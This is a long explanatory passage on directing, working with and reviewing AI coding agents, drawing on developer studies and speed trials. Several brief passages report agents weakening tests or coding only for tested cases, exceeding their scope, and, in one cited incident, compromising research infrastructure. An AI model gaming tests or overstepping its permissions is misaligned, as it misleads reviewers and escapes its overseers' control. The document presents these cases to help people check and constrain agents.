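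The email brief could lead to a similar request. The agent can mark an email as sent either before or after passing it to the email service. If the server crashes between the two steps, marking it first loses the email, and marking it afterwards sends it twice. Unless the email service can recognise duplicates, the agent cannot fully meet both (a) and (c). The director might prefer a rare duplicate, because a customer who hears nothing may order again. The agent could not have worked out this business decision from the code.

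In the published example, the requirement that some of the service's older addresses stay unlimited appears among the brief's known pitfalls, not in its success criteria. The sample merge-readiness pack lists evidence for each criterion but none for the older addresses. A reviewer who relied on the pack could therefore approve a change that cut off old customers. Anything that must remain true belongs in the criteria, even if it also appears as background.

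One model may follow a MentorScript rule that another model, or a later version of the same model, ignores. A correction can also reflect one reviewer's passing preference, which the agent would apply for years if it became a rule. The whole scheme is a research proposal, and nobody has yet shown that teams using all six documents do better than teams using a good brief and a pull request.

### Specification-driven development

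Many teams already use a simpler form of this idea, called specification-driven development. The team writes down how the software should behave, and agents plan, build and check their work from that document. The practice is partly a reaction to vibe coding, in which a developer asks for something in a chat and adjusts the result until it seems right. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that the intent then disappears with the chat, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. The study found specification files in more than 73,000 public code repositories, nearly all first added in 2025 or later.

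The specification can have more or less authority over the code. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* distinguishes three arrangements:

- Spec-first: the team writes the specification before the code, and the two may later drift apart.
- Spec-anchored: the team maintains both, and tests check that they still agree.
- Spec-as-source: developers edit only the specification, and AI generates the code from it.

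*From Prompt to Process* (2026) describes GitHub's Spec Kit, which has separate commands for a constitution (the project's lasting principles), a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and the implementation. OpenSpec offers a lighter process. Spec Kit's constitution serves much the same purpose as a MentorScript, and its specification and plan cover most of a BriefingScript. *Agentic Software Engineering* adds more guidance for when the agent is running, particularly rules on when it must ask for help and what evidence it must return.

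*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification as a contract between people and agents. Reviewers can judge the work against it, and a newcomer can read it instead of reconstructing old conversations. The paper relies mostly on practitioners' reports, talks and preprints, and Díaz and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured how spec-driven development affects a team.

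Benchmarks provide some narrower evidence. *CodeSpec* (2026) tested an agent that works from executable specifications, which a computer can run as checks. On 200 feature-building tasks, its pass rate was 49.9%, compared with 41.1% for Claude Code with the same underlying model. The agent fully resolved 28 tasks and Claude Code resolved 23, at average costs of $0.16 and $0.10 respectively. The gain in finished features is small, and a benchmark is weak evidence about specifications that people write and maintain.

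Critics object that heavy specifications bring back sequential planning, often called "waterfall". A waterfall team settles all its requirements before it designs anything and finishes the design before it writes code, so mistakes in the requirements may surface only months later, when the first users try the product. *Agentic Software Engineering* acknowledges this risk but says a brief can start short and grow through exchanges with the agent. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* adds that an agent can help draft a specification in minutes, which may remove the effort that used to put teams off. It leaves open whether today's specifications avoid the older problems.

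Fast drafting answers only part of the objection, because people still have to read the draft. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied student projects and found 27 prompts asking an agent to write the specification, the shortest of which was four words long. In six projects, agents had committed every specification. Only 39% of the lines added across the projects came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. These were students, but a professional under deadline could easily do the same, and then the specification would contain the agent's guesses about what the director wanted.

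Speed is the strongest reason to think waterfall won't fully return. If an agent can build a small feature in an hour, the director can find and correct a mistake in the specification the same afternoon. A team loses that advantage when it specifies a large system in full before running any of it. For uncertain work, a short brief and an early trial are better than a long document.

### How professionals direct agents

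Experienced developers seem to prefer giving agents only a few steps at a time. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience. Two of the observed developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let an agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt.

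In a survey, 28 respondents said agents suited well-defined plans, and 2 disagreed. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks thought agents were unsuitable for them. For high-level planning, 13 found agents suitable and 23 did not. Some who used agents for planning wanted a partner to argue with and made the decisions themselves.

Developers supervised agents more closely when they knew the work. Nine who were working in their own field reviewed every change. Three with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead the implementation and did not always read the code, although they watched its decisions and tested what it produced. This is understandable because unfamiliar code takes longer to read, but it means that directors scrutinized the code least when they were least able to anticipate its faults.

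The survey drew on people active in AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those invited replied, so it probably overstates enthusiasm for agents. Agents have also improved since 2025, so directors may now delegate larger pieces of work than the median of 1.8 steps suggests.

Anthropic's study covers far more people in less detail. It measured how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

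Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. A new user who refuses an action at an approval prompt is also supervising, so more interruptions need not mean more supervision overall. Claude Code requires approval by default, so part of the change may be people finding the setting that turns it off. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent mistakes.

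Knowing why an agent's work stops can help people write briefs. Claude sorted 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. In 32% of the interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which a fuller brief might have made unnecessary. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

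OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers agent tasks run by the company's researchers over the previous six months. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The figure doesn't distinguish a one-line reminder from an intervention that saved the task, and some of the tasks might have succeeded anyway. Still, OpenAI concluded that agents need significant human steering to succeed, especially as tasks become more complex.

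Interventions may become rarer as agents improve. At Anthropic, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled. A director should still plan to be available during a long task, because a director who leaves it running overnight can't correct the agent as it works.

### How directing fails

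Directors often leave out what seems too obvious to mention. *Agentic Software Engineering* cites an analysis of 2,303 files of standing instructions for agents. Developers mostly used these files to describe how the code worked and how to build it, and specified security and performance requirements far less often. An agent that receives no security requirement may choose the simplest design that works. Asking the agent to list its assumptions before it starts reveals some of these gaps, though the agent may overlook the same things as the director.

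If a brief's only goal is passing tests, an agent can weaken the tests or write code that handles only the tested cases. Even without these shortcuts, passing tests doesn't reliably show that a fix is correct. *Agentic Software Engineering* reports that Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) retested plausible fixes for real software faults and found that 29.6% were wrong or changed the program's behaviour in unintended ways. Current models may do better, but the brief should still put the outcome first and treat the tests as evidence for it. Barring the agent from editing existing tests also helps.

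Mistakes take more work to fix when a director intervenes late. Suppose an agent makes a wrong choice in the second of ten steps, and each later step depends on it. A director who notices after step 3 has two steps to redo, while one who notices at the end has nine. The best time to check the agent's work is therefore just after the first decision that much of the later work depends on. In the email task, that is the choice of how to recognise a repeated notice.

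Agents also exceed their scope. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections of code or installing unneeded packages. Clear instructions don't reliably prevent this. At the company studied in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), developers gave two agent set-ups detailed specifications under the same procedure. One generally kept to them within a few attempts, but the other more often broke the specified data types and the boundaries between parts of the system, and developers had to step in.

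Written limits therefore need enforced permissions behind them. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which they trained and restored it with significant additional restrictions. The shop can apply similar restrictions on a small scale by having its repository reject any change the agent makes outside the payment-notice code. Permissions cannot enforce every limit, since the agent may still rewrite far more of that code than the fix requires. The brief has to cover limits that depend on judgement, and a person has to check that the agent kept to them.

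## Performing tasks together with agents

A director can write a good brief and go to a meeting while the agent works. A performer stays inside the task, with the same files and test results open as the agent, and does some of the steps by hand. The work goes in short turns:

1. Look at the problem directly, before reading the agent's explanation of it.
2. Tell the agent any relevant facts that it cannot find in the files.
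3. Give it one step whose result takes only a few minutes to check.
4. Run or read the result.
5. Keep it, edit it or throw it away.
6. Decide who takes the next step.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the task is finished or the performer hands the rest of it to the agent. The boundary between performing and directing is loose. The developers Huang and colleagues watched typically gave agents about two steps per prompt, so they were probably doing some of both.

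Like the developers in Park and colleagues' study, Fowler finds it easier, when he is working at his best, to change code himself than to explain the change to a chatbot. One reason is that explaining a change well can require knowing most of the solution. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) quotes an engineer who asked an AI tool to track the width of a component on a web page. The request worked only after the engineer named the exact technique and when to apply it, which is nearly enough knowledge to write the code.

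Supplying facts is hard because experienced people have never written down much of what they know. Anthropic (2025) interviewed an engineer who called this "the cold start problem". The engineer knew how the team's code worked, Claude did not, and doing the job by hand seemed easier than perfecting a prompt. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor, some handing over the whole task and others working through subtasks with the agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that their study found missing tacit knowledge to be the main barrier to using the agent well. People often don't think of a fact like this until a wrong result reminds them of it, so a performer who sees every result can supply facts that a director would have left out of the brief.

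### Debugging a production fault

Debugging suits this way of working because nobody can write a full brief for a fault whose cause is unknown. It was also the most common daily use of Claude in Anthropic's survey of its own staff, reported by 55% of them.

Suppose the online shop's checkout starts failing in the evenings. On three nights in a row, about forty customers wait half a minute, see an error page and give up. An engineer works on the fault with an agent that can read the logs and the code but cannot change the live site.

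The engineer places an order the next morning and it goes through, so the fault comes and goes. The agent reads three days of logs in a few minutes and finds that every failure happened between 8:00 and 8:12 pm, while the checkout was waiting to update the table of stock levels. The agent suggests that the evening rush has used up the database's connections, and proposes raising the limit.

The engineer asks for the number of orders in each hour. Lunchtime is twice as busy and has no failures, so the explanation is wrong. The agent then blames a slow piece of code, but that code runs all day. The engineer stops asking for explanations and thinks about who else uses the stock table. The warehouse began a late shift this week. Its manager exports the stock list to a spreadsheet at the end of each shift, which used to end at six in the morning and now ends at eight in the evening. The export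 runs from the manager's own computer, and the repository has no record of it.

The export locks the table so that the figures can't change halfway through. Once the engineer explains this, the agent writes a script that runs the same export on the test system while placing test orders. The orders fail during the export but succeed without it.

The engineer phones the warehouse and asks the manager to postpone that night's export until morning. The delay protects the evening's customers and tests the diagnosis, since the checkout should work at eight if the diagnosis is right. The permanent fix is to make the export read from a copy of the database. The goal is clear and the script can check the result, so the engineer writes a brief and gives the whole fix to the agent.

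The performer should take over from the agent when:

- two explanations in a row fail to fit the evidence;
- the missing fact is probably in somebody's memory;
- the next step affects the live system or another person's work;
- making an edit would be quicker than describing it.

The performer can hand the whole task to the agent once they know the cause, have a test that can show whether the repair works, and have no more facts to add. The limit of two explanations is a rule of thumb, but some limit is useful because an agent can produce plausible causes indefinitely. If the engineer had acted on the first explanation and raised the connection limit at nine in the evening, the change could have looked like a success, because the failures would already have stopped for the night.

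### How engineers' effort has shifted

In October 2024, Vella and Blincoe surveyed 158 professional software engineers who used AI coding tools, and they surveyed 95 of them again in April 2025. The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). By April, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing code was the only task with an average rating above the midpoint of 3, at 3.15.

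Vella and Blincoe measured the shift from creating to verifying by subtracting the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53 in six months, a statistically significant increase, although neither average changed significantly by itself.

In her own account of the research, Vella pointed out that the time saved on writing code did not go into design, although many people had expected it to. On a scale where 3 means no change, design averaged 2.94 in the first survey and 2.89 in the second. Some of the time may have gone into prompting and correcting AI, which the six tasks did not cover. An engineer who reads and rejects a suggestion within ten seconds may not think of that as code review.

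Working in turns can also be tiring. In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27%. One respondent complained of switching context more often while the AI produced code.

The study left out people who had tried AI tools and given up, which probably makes the results look too favorable. New Zealand accounted for 41% of the first group, and the most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, not today's agents. Fowler suspects that better models have accelerated the shift since then.

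*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* surveyed Microsoft developers in August 2026. Of the 4,000 invited, 8.9% responded. An optional question asked whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Three AI models sorted the 331 usable answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved. Although the question asked about new abilities, 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort. Of the 12.4% that described new work created by AI, about half mentioned directing or supervising agents.

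One developer's answer shows why speed is an incomplete measure. Updating some web pages by hand would have taken 80 hours, and writing a program to do it without AI perhaps 30, so the developer would never have done either. With AI, the program took one hour. That saved 79 hours over the manual work, but without AI the pages would have stayed as they were, so the developer actually spent an extra hour and got them updated.

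In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. The results are a useful but old baseline. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

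The respondents also recalled using Claude in 28% of their work a year earlier and gaining 20% in productivity. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked them to choose their earlier usage from bands 20 percentage points wide. It also began by asking for their names, which may have discouraged employees of an AI company from admitting that its product didn't help them. A newer Anthropic survey covers about 9,700 Claude users, not only engineers. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 18% of them thought AI could handle at least 60% of their tasks. That figure reflects their opinion of what AI could do more than how much they let it do.

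Self-reports like these are good evidence of how work feels but weak evidence of how long it takes. The averages can also mislead, because Anthropic staff's answers about time saved fell into two clusters, and some said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. They attributed this to cleaning up its code and having to understand code they hadn't written. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, likewise reports that time saved in writing code often goes into checking and prompting.

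### Trials of speed

METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong these perceptions can be. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. According to *IACDM* (2026), the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

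The trial is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the developers worked interactively, mainly using Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that predate the current generation of agents. But the gap between the time developers believed they had saved and the measured result is still a reason to distrust a developer's impression of having saved time.

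Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data behind the 19% figure and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages across tasks. The choice of average can even determine whether AI appears to save time. Suppose AI turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and cuts a 10-hour task to 9 hours. The average change per task is a 20% increase, but the total time, which a manager counting hours would care about, falls by 9%.

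Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, with AI or without, so nobody can observe how long it would have taken the other way. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which tasks a developer should do with AI.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the change in task time when developers could use AI, so a negative figure means they were faster.

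| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but the main weakness of the estimates is selection bias. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

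Leaving such tasks out of a trial could hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has two of them, and eight others that take five hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial would show no saving.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long one task had taken. The Microsoft survey describes the same habit. One respondent said individual tasks might not finish any faster, but more got done in the same period. Timing each task separately would miss that gain.

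METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% for different groups of tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured high speedups and does not offer these figures as a best guess.

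Timing also misses mistakes that come to light later. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a report that would take 90 minutes by hand. One finds and corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other doesn't check and finishes in 6. To compare ways of working fairly, Lijo subtracts the cost of extra mistakes from the time saved:

net saving = minutes saved per task − (extra defects per task × minutes each defect costs later)

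If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when a defect takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

Few trials have tested newer agents, and most of those don't answer this question. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised trials, but all were published by 2025. The studies measured different outcomes, including completion time, the number of code changes and lines of code.

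*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), a controlled study, compared agents with copilots, which suggest code as a person works. Participants reported understanding the agent's work less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), also a controlled study, found that people with agents completed their first task more accurately but understood the code less. They were also better at extending that code later without an agent, but this advantage reversed when the researchers accounted for how well the first task had gone, so it seems to have come from starting with better code. Weaker understanding matters to an engineer who will have to repair the code during the next outage, apart from any longer-term loss of skill.

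### When hands-on work beats full delegation

METR's trials compared work with AI to work without it, and developers in the AI group could use it however they liked. The trials therefore do not show whether a person should work alongside an agent or hand it the entire task. The case for hands-on performing comes mostly from observation and from the reasons engineers give.

The best-supported reason for a person to do part of the work is that the agent lacks context, a problem that appears in both Kumar and colleagues' observations and Anthropic's interviews. It also makes sense for a person to do short tasks. One Anthropic engineer usually didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Anthropic staff also made design decisions themselves when these depended on taste or on knowing the organisation, and they reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning.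 A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would notice. A performer with that experience can reject such an idea before the agent builds on it.

However, some companies already delegate a great deal to agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code. The count doesn't show how difficult the changes were, but it makes a general rule in favour of hands-on work hard to defend.

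The boundary is also moving quickly. In the six months before Anthropic's 2025 survey, the number of actions Claude Code typically took before needing human input rose from about 10 to 20. Designing and planning code grew from 1% to 10% of its use, and new features from 14% to 37%. Anthropic's automation index rose sharply during 2026, so the 0–20% of their work that most staff said in 2025 they could fully delegate is probably out of date.

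Stronger models should first erode the advantages people get from technical skill. Agents' lack of context may last longer, and the usual tests of agents measure little of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that the tasks METR uses to measure the length of job an AI can complete have clear scope, automatic scoring and little outside context. METR rates these tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work. The average task scores 3.2, and none scores above 8. A model could do far better on these tasks and still have no way of knowing about the warehouse manager's spreadsheet.

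Writing things down could remove that obstacle without a better model. If the engineer records the warehouse export for future agents, an agent could check for it unaided next time. Several of the Microsoft developers were already turning what they knew into specifications, tests and standing instructions. The phone call to the warehouse raises a question of permission instead. An agent could probably send the same request today, but the shop has to decide whether it may ask a colleague to change their work.

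Each time a team adopts a new model, it can check whether hands-on work is still worthwhile. It lists about twenty tasks that people would normally do together with an agent, then tosses a coin for each to decide whether to delegate it fully. The team records the minutes people spend on each task, including repairs, and any defects found over the following month. It should finalize the list before the first toss and complete every task, to avoid the selection bias that spoiled METR's follow-up. With twenty tasks, the team will detect only a large difference, but a small one would hardly justify changing how it works.

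## Assessing what agents produce

When a team hands an agent a whole task, nobody has watched the code take shape. The assessor gets a finished pull request, usually with a confident description and a list of passed tests. Assessing it takes six steps:

1. Run the automated checks.
2. Confirm that the tests test the right thing.
3. Compare what the software does with the brief.
4. Read the high-risk parts line by line.
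5. Look for shortcuts.
6. Accept the change, return it or reject it, and record why.

The quick steps come first so that the assessor doesn't spend an hour reading code that would fail a two-minute test. Morris (2026), in *Taking Agentic Engineering End to End*, describes a similar trade-off along the whole route to a live product. Checks during development are fast and use fairly few resources, but they rely on simulated parts. Checks on the integrated system are slower but more realistic. Evidence from the live product is the most useful, but it comes late and at some risk to customers.

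### One change under assessment

Suppose the agent returns its fix for the online shop's duplicate emails. With the director's agreement, it has added a database table that lists the payment notices already handled. When a notice arrives, the new code checks the table. If the notice isn't there, the code sends the email and adds the notice to the table.

The automated checks pass, including the tests, a scan for known security faults and the repository's rule against edits outside the payment-notice code. The assessor reruns them on the final version because the agent may have changed something after its own last run.

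Under condition (a), a repeated notice must not produce a second email. The agent's test for this fails on the old code and passes on the new, as the brief asked. But the test sends the second copy only after the shop has dealt with the first, and condition (a) also covers copies that arrive at the same time. When the assessor edits the test to send both at once, the customer gets two emails, because the code looks up each copy before it has recorded the other. The assessor can also expose a weak test by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by deleting the lookup, and seeing whether any test fails.

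Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that the tests in a pull request often check one specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well. A failed test is therefore worth checking before the assessor blames the code.

Next, the assessor uses the software. They place two orders as one customer and receive two emails. They switch off the test email service for ten minutes, and the confirmation arrives once the service is back. When a change has passed its development tests, Morris suggests asking whether the environment it will run in could affect its behaviour. Asking this would have exposed the three servers in the login example.

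The pull request has 400 changed lines, but only about 30 of them determine whether a notice is a repeat. The assessor reads those one by one and skims the rest. Code that handles money, passwords, permissions or deletion deserves the same close reading. One of the 30 lines removes entries from the table after 24 hours to keep it small, but the payment provider may repeat a notice for up to three days. Nobody could find this fault from the changed lines alone, because the three-day period is in the provider's manual.

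The assessor spends a few minutes looking for shortcuts: deleted or loosened tests, code that checks for the values used in a test, errors that the code catches and ignores, and time limits raised until a test stopped failing. Some shortcuts are visible only when the assessor compares the work with the design. The engineer behind the blog Tech Trenches describes an agent that used a stock icon library where the design specified a custom drawing. Across 17 pull requests, he counted 32 corrections after the agent had written its code.

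The assessor returns the email fix with this note:

> I'm returning this work. Two copies of a notice that arrive together still trigger two emails, which breaks condition (a). The table keeps notices for only 24 hours, but the provider resends them for up to three days. Each case needs a test.

Returning a change for repair makes sense when the approach is sound and the faults are specific. Rejecting it is better when the approach is wrong, since each repair would build on the mistake. If the brief caused the fault, the assessor raises the objection with the director. When assessors write down their reasons, the team can count how many reviews find a real defect.

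### Why agent code is different to review

An engineer reviewing a colleague's pull request knows whether the colleague has worked on that part of the system before and can ask why an odd line is there. An agent's code, comments and description tend to be equally polished whether or not the agent had the facts it needed, so the reviewer gets fewer clues from their appearance about where the faults are.

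In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI pull requests less. When assessing these, respondents also put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and on whether the change was small.

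They also wanted a different kind of evidence. For AI-written code, 55.2% would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient, compared with 28.5% for a person's code, and fewer would settle for good test coverage. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a colleague's. Some would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check whether the results matched. Checking the logic independently makes sense because the same agent often writes both the code and its tests, so a misunderstanding can end up in both.

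Reviewers can also judge complexity differently depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, interviewed 32 practitioners after a code review experiment. A game developer assumed that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for the effort, but found the same complexity suspicious in AI code. Others disagreed about which faults to expect. A test manager thought people made more logical errors and AI made more quality problems, while a software developer expected AI code to pass the tests and still be logically wrong. Reviewers with such different expectations will check for different things, so a team gets more consistent reviews if it writes down what to check.

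### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well an assessor separates good changes from bad ones. The hit rate is the share of defective changes the assessor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes the assessor rejects.

Suppose agents submit 100 changes and 20 are defective. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% catches 14 of those and lets 6 through. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same reviewer wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 sound changes and accepts 72. The team therefore accepts 78 changes, 6 of them defective. Now suppose the agents submit twice as many, the reviewer has less time for each, and the hit rate falls to 50%:

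| | 100 changes, hit rate 70% | 200 changes, hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes submitted | 20 | 40 |
| Defects caught | 14 | 20 |
| Defects accepted | 6 | 20 |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Sound changes accepted | 72 | 144 |
| All changes accepted | 78 | 164 |
| Defective share of accepted changes | 7.7% | 12.2% |

The team ships about twice as much work, but more than three times as many defects. If reviewers had still caught 70% of defects, 12 would have passed. Of the 14 extra defects, 6 come from the larger volume and 8 from weaker reviewing.

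Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. A strict reviewer might catch 85% of the defects but reject 30% of the sound changes. Of the original 100 changes, that reviewer would let only 3 defective ones through but send 24 good ones back for unnecessary work.

The earlier rule for deciding when a review pays left these false alarms out. If f is the false-alarm rate and R the cost of handling one, a review pays when

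p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

where p is still the chance of a defect, d the hit rate, L the loss and c the cost of the review. In the earlier example, a $40 review was worth $60. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it pays only if each false alarm costs less than about $210.

A team can measure both rates by adding some changes that contain planted defects, and others it knows to be sound, to its normal reviews. It then has to keep the planted defects out of the product.

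### Experiments on people who review AI work

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would lower an assessor's hit rate. There is only weak evidence that telling reviewers AI wrote the code helps.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether a note said the code's author had used AI and whether the author was presented as a junior or a principal engineer. The AI note made no detectable difference to any rating. Presenting the author as a principal engineer raised ratings of both the author and the code.

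Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves, which may explain the result. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI marked down authors who had used it. The experiment also measured opinions of the code, not how many defects reviewers found. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. The seniority effect suggests a risk that code written by an agent will get an easier review if a principal engineer submits it.

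Khojah and colleagues recorded where their 32 participants looked as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent longer on a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer (about 15 seconds) on a complex passage of 25 lines. The length of their eye movements, a measure of how closely people scan, did not change, although many said they had been more thorough. The researchers did not score whether anyone found the planted faults, but an older study they cite linked time spent on faulty code to the number of bugs found, so the extra time may have helped.

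Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, varying the authorship label and the complexity of the code. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Smaller and simpler pull requests therefore look like a better safeguard than a warning that AI wrote the code.

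Tools meant to help reviewers can also introduce automation bias. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code, some starting from an AI-generated review. Those developers concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, summarise what appears to be the same experiment. They add that the AI reviews led people to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. An assessor can avoid some of this bias by reading the high-risk code before opening the AI's review.

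In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had found useful ways to handle the other main difficulties, such as inaccurate comments, but not this one.

A reviewer may also trust an AI-written description of the change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent links a pull request to the wrong issue and the pull request's author approves the link without checking it. Later agents then summarise the change in the wrong context and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. This is an argument about a proposed system, not an experimental result, but it is another good reason to read the changed code before its description.

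In research outside software, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining people and AI tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better, probably because people overruled the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Assessing is a decision task, so adding a person to a good AI reviewer, or an AI to a good human one, may not improve the decision.

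The same meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation of the AI's output. That is discouraging for teams that hope an agent's explanation of its reasoning will help reviewers tell good work from bad, although the experiments predate coding agents and few resembled code review.

There is even less research on time pressure in this setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice on a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), and notes that the experiment did not involve software review. In it, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The fall in the hit rate from 70%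 to 50% in the worked example is therefore an assumption, not a measured effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the topics still needing controlled studies with AI-written pull requests.

### When experts overruled a success

An automated check can also create false confidence when no AI reviewer is involved. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether maintainers would merge code that passes SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem when its code passes the associated tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them who or what had written each one.

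The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some changes did not fix the problem and others broke something else, but many failed on code quality, for example by ignoring the project's conventions.

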